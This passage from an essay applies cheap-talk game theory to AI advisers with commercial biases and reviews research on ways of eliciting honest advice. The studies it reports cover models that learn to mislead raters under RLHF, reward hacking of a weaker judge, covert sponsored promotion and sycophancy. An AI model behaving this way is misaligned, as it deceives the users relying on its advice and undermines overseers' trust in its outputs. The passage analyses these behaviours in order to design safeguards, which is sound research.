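However, training can reward biased advice even if the model has no such aim and does no such reasoning. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game with a simple learning algorithm. For each state, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff and sends messages with higher estimates more often. It has no model of the decision-maker, who always knows how it currently chooses messages and responds as well as he can.

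When the algorithm has an upward bias, its messages never stabilize. In the simulations, it typically uses a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold it reveals almost everything, but the message for the next state up always gives the algorithm a slightly better outcome, so it keeps inflating its reports and the user keeps correcting for this. Trial and error therefore produces the same exaggeration as strategic reasoning. The exaggeration does less harm than the theory predicts, since both parties do better than in the best equilibrium, but users who are slow to notice it would do worse.

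Language models can learn to mislead in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports this for models trained on human ratings of their answers, although nobody had instructed or prompted them to do so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes simulations in which models trained on users' feedback learned harmful behaviour that appeared only when certain cues were present.

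The cloud example shows how this could produce a spillover. Recommending functions scores higher there even when containers are better, so training that reinforces the highest-scoring answers would teach the assistant to recommend functions, even if it doesn't understand why they score higher. This happens only if the score includes the choice of provider, because an honest recommendation scores best when the score covers only the design. None of these studies trained a model on two linked decisions, so the strength of the effect is unknown.

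### Rankings instead of ratings

An adviser who wants every action raised by the same amount can still rank the issues honestly, because her bias cancels out when she compares them. Likewise, an AI system can rank options honestly if its bias is about the same for each one.

Most of the evidence comes from language models that grade the answers of other models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 such judgements. Asking a judge about more questions averages out the luck of which questions it gets, but it doesn't remove the judge's partiality towards particular systems. With a single judge, reliability therefore cannot exceed

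σ*ₛ*² / (σ*ₛ*² + σ*ₛⱼ*²),

where σ*ₛ*² is the variance due to real differences between the systems and σ*ₛⱼ*² is the variance due to judges' differing views of particular systems. When judges scored answers from 0 to 5, this limit was between 0.60 and 0.79 on three public sets of questions. It was higher, between 0.80 and 0.93, when Anand used only current judges and included a fourth set. When judges instead said which of two answers was better, the limit was 0.986.

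Comparison introduced a new bias toward the first answer. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than second. A user can largely cancel this bias by asking again with the order reversed.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, concluded by contrast that scoring answers separately is safer than comparing them directly. When they rewrote the answer a judge had liked less to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, the judge's preference reversed in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases with separate scoring. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, judges gave them tied scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons.

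The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Anand measured how consistently judges separate the systems, and judges who all prefer confident prose will agree even when the confident answer is worse. Tripathi and colleagues used four open models from 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so their exact rates may not apply to current systems.

Other studies are also mixed. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier findings that comparisons are more stable than scores and closer to human judgement. It also cites evidence of cycles, in which a model prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, so its answers don't form a ranking. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparisons matched human scores better than ratings did only because of where the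 ratings fell on the scale. The advantage disappeared after recalibration, so a user who needs only the order could get it from the ratings.

This differs from the theory, where ratings fail because the adviser inflates them until they mean nothing. A model that adds one point to every score does no harm, since the differences between scores remain correct. Rankings are more valuable if training has taught a model to inflate its ratings strategically. The judges in these studies had no stake in the result, so the studies can't show how well rankings would resist strategic inflation.

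Rankings don't remove a preference for one option. According to *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models strongly favoured certain brands when products were otherwise identical, but this preference no longer dominated when the products differed in quality. Such a preference matters mainly when the options are similar in quality. A commercial instruction can have a stronger effect, as in the case of the sponsored flights that cost nearly twice as much.

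The company can therefore use rankings of options that the assistant has no reason to treat differently. If the assistant favours A, the company should distrust A's place in a ranking of cloud providers but can put more trust in the order of B and C. Ranking functions against containers is no safer than rating them, because the bias towards A favours functions either way.

### A second system

Two advisers can reveal everything if their biases are not parallel and each knows the facts exactly. Neither condition is easy to meet with AI systems.

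Suppose the company consults one assistant that favours A and another that favours B. Their biases are opposite but lie along the same line, so Battaglini's construction doesn't apply. It would be more useful to pair the first assistant with one that has no preference between providers, even if that one had a bias towards elaborate designs. The company could then ask that assistant about the provider and the first one about the design, but it would have to know both biases to do this. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues found that several models favoured the same few cloud companies, so a second model chosen at random might well share the first one's bias.

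A further problem is that both systems may make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Comparing their answers would therefore reveal a problem in only 40% of these cases, instead of 67%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. More accurate systems may therefore be less useful as checks on each other, although each will be wrong less often.

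Taking a majority vote among many models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic also share confident errors, but it had only 12 such cases and the result was not statistically significant.

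These studies measured shared errors on factual questions. Two systems could make the same factual mistakes but have different commercial biases, or the reverse, so the company would have to check for both shared mistakes and shared biases.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Because the systems are assigned opposing positions, the user doesn't have to find systems with suitable biases. Debate is closer to Krishna and Morgan's model, in which experts rebut each other on a single issue, than to Battaglini's construction.

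Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for opposite answers to questions on little-known scientific and technological topics. People judged 41.3% of questions correctly before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single system argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose 6.9% with debate and fell 1.3% with a single adviser.

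Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a linked question. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably get several questions about them wrong. Participants read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answered a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on linked questions like this rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transferred, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the result provides no real evidence of transfer.

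When language models were the judges, the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance. In earlier work that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped more consistently when the debaters had seen a text that the judge had not, which is the usual situation in cheap-talk models.

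Debate can also improve the systems themselves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge remained reliable for much longer when a critic argued against each answer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew to be correct.

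The critic also had to be held to limits of up to 150 words. In early runs without them, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Debate may also become less effective as the gap in ability widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate was the most successful, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

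The company would therefore learn more by having one system argue for functions and another for containers than by asking both for a recommendation and checking whether they agree. It should assign the positions itself, because two systems left to choose may make the same mistake. A person should make the final decision, since the benefits of such a debate are clearer when the judge is human.

### Separate sessions

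The company could ask about the design in one conversation and about the provider in another. This works only if neither conversation affects the other and the company doesn't use the answer about one decision to make the other.

Separate sessions protect the assistant's answers from irrelevant material. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports tests in which models chose between a more and a less cautious action, sometimes after reading accounts of past successes or failures that gave no reason to change the choice. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious action about half the time without this material, and less than 1% of the time after reading about failures.

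The same thing happened when five open models had to choose the cheapest product that met a user's requirements. Reviews that praised irrelevant features of a worse product raised its chance of being chosen by 19 percentage points, and reviews that criticised such features raised it by 17 points. Merely mentioning a product therefore seems to help it, so an assistant that has just discussed provider A at length might favour A in its next answer, whatever it said about A.

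Instructions to ignore such material only partly work. When Zheng and colleagues told models to read critically, the effect of the negative accounts fell by about 37%, but the effect of the positive ones did not fall. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that errors earlier in a conversation continue to distort a model's reasoning even after someone has pointed them out. A new session leaves the material out. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a new session, so that the model's first answer doesn't become the starting point for its judgement.

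When a model answers several questions in one response, its judgment on one can also affect its judgment on another. Psychologists call this a halo effect. For example, a teacher who likes an essay's style may also give its argument a higher mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found such effects in twelve models that scored essays, with an average correlation of 0.26 between the marks for different criteria after statistical adjustment. When models and people used the same scoring scheme, no model showed a larger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to ask about one criterion at a time.

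A new conversation may not be fully separate, however, because some assistants save short notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that three popular memory systems may make models more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The company therefore has to switch memory off as well as start a new chat. Even then, each session uses the same trained model and the same standing instructions from whoever runs it, so a bias from either remains.

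More importantly, the company can still combine answers from separate sessions, which is enough for a spillover. If it hears "functions" and then chooses A because A hosts functions well, the first answer has affected the second decision, whether the company asked about A in another session or never asked at all.

A model that learned by trial and error to recommend functions may keep recommending them even if the company chooses a provider before asking about the design. For the model to give honest advice in this case, its input would have to indicate that the provider is fixed, and its training would have to include enough similar cases for it to behave differently.

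Asking about each decision separately also rules out comparisons between them, which may be the only advice a very biased adviser can credibly give. Separate sessions are a good way to avoid contamination between topics, but they don't solve the problem of linked decisions.

### Known motives

An adviser who always wants the same thing can be credible if the decision-maker knows exactly what that is. A "sponsored" label gives a user much less information, because it shows which product the assistant favours but not how strongly, or how the preference has affected the rest of its advice.

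Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested such labels on people choosing an e-book. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. The last column of the table shows detection, which is the share of the books participants named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
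|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot that actively promoted them | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by about 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Participants may have known about the promotion without knowing how to correct for it. They may also not have minded, because a sponsored book chosen at random isn't necessarily bad. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who preferred to keep their book rather than take a dollar fell by only about 5 points in the groups that had faced active promotion.

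More detailed disclosure can work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some, the interface highlighted manipulative wording during the conversation, named the tactic and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of participants who saw no disclosures.

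This figure isn't directly comparable with the effect of the labels, because one experiment measured beliefs and the other measured choices. Every participant in the later study also faced a manipulative chatbot, so the study can't show whether such warnings would make people distrust honest advice. The interface points out manipulation in the chatbot's text, but a recommendation of functions over containers may contain no flattery or pressure. The company would therefore need to know that the assistant gains when customers choose A, and that choosing functions makes that choice more likely.

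Disclosure is harder still when the bias depends on the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed with users more readily when they had a stored profile of them. Models also echoed users' views more when the context told them more about the user. The effects varied between models, and a profile didn't increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses invented users to separate two possible causes, a profile that matches the user and a conversation that reveals personal details.

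Suppose an assistant always reports a number halfway between the truth and the user's own guess. If the truth is 0.6, a user who guessed 0.2 hears 0.4, and one who guessed 0.8 hears 0.7. If they knew the rule, either could work out the truth by doubling the answer and subtracting their guess. But a public statement that the assistant "tends to agree with users" doesn't specify how much weight it gives a user's opinion, or what it thinks that opinion is.

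Flattery could also link decisions that have nothing to do with a sponsor. An assistant whose memory includes a company's enthusiasm for provider A might recommend functions to that company, but containers to one that had complained about A. Switching off memory and asking neutral questions should reduce this. But the assistant still needs details of a company's budget and existing contracts to give useful advice, and it may be able to infer the company's opinion of A from those.
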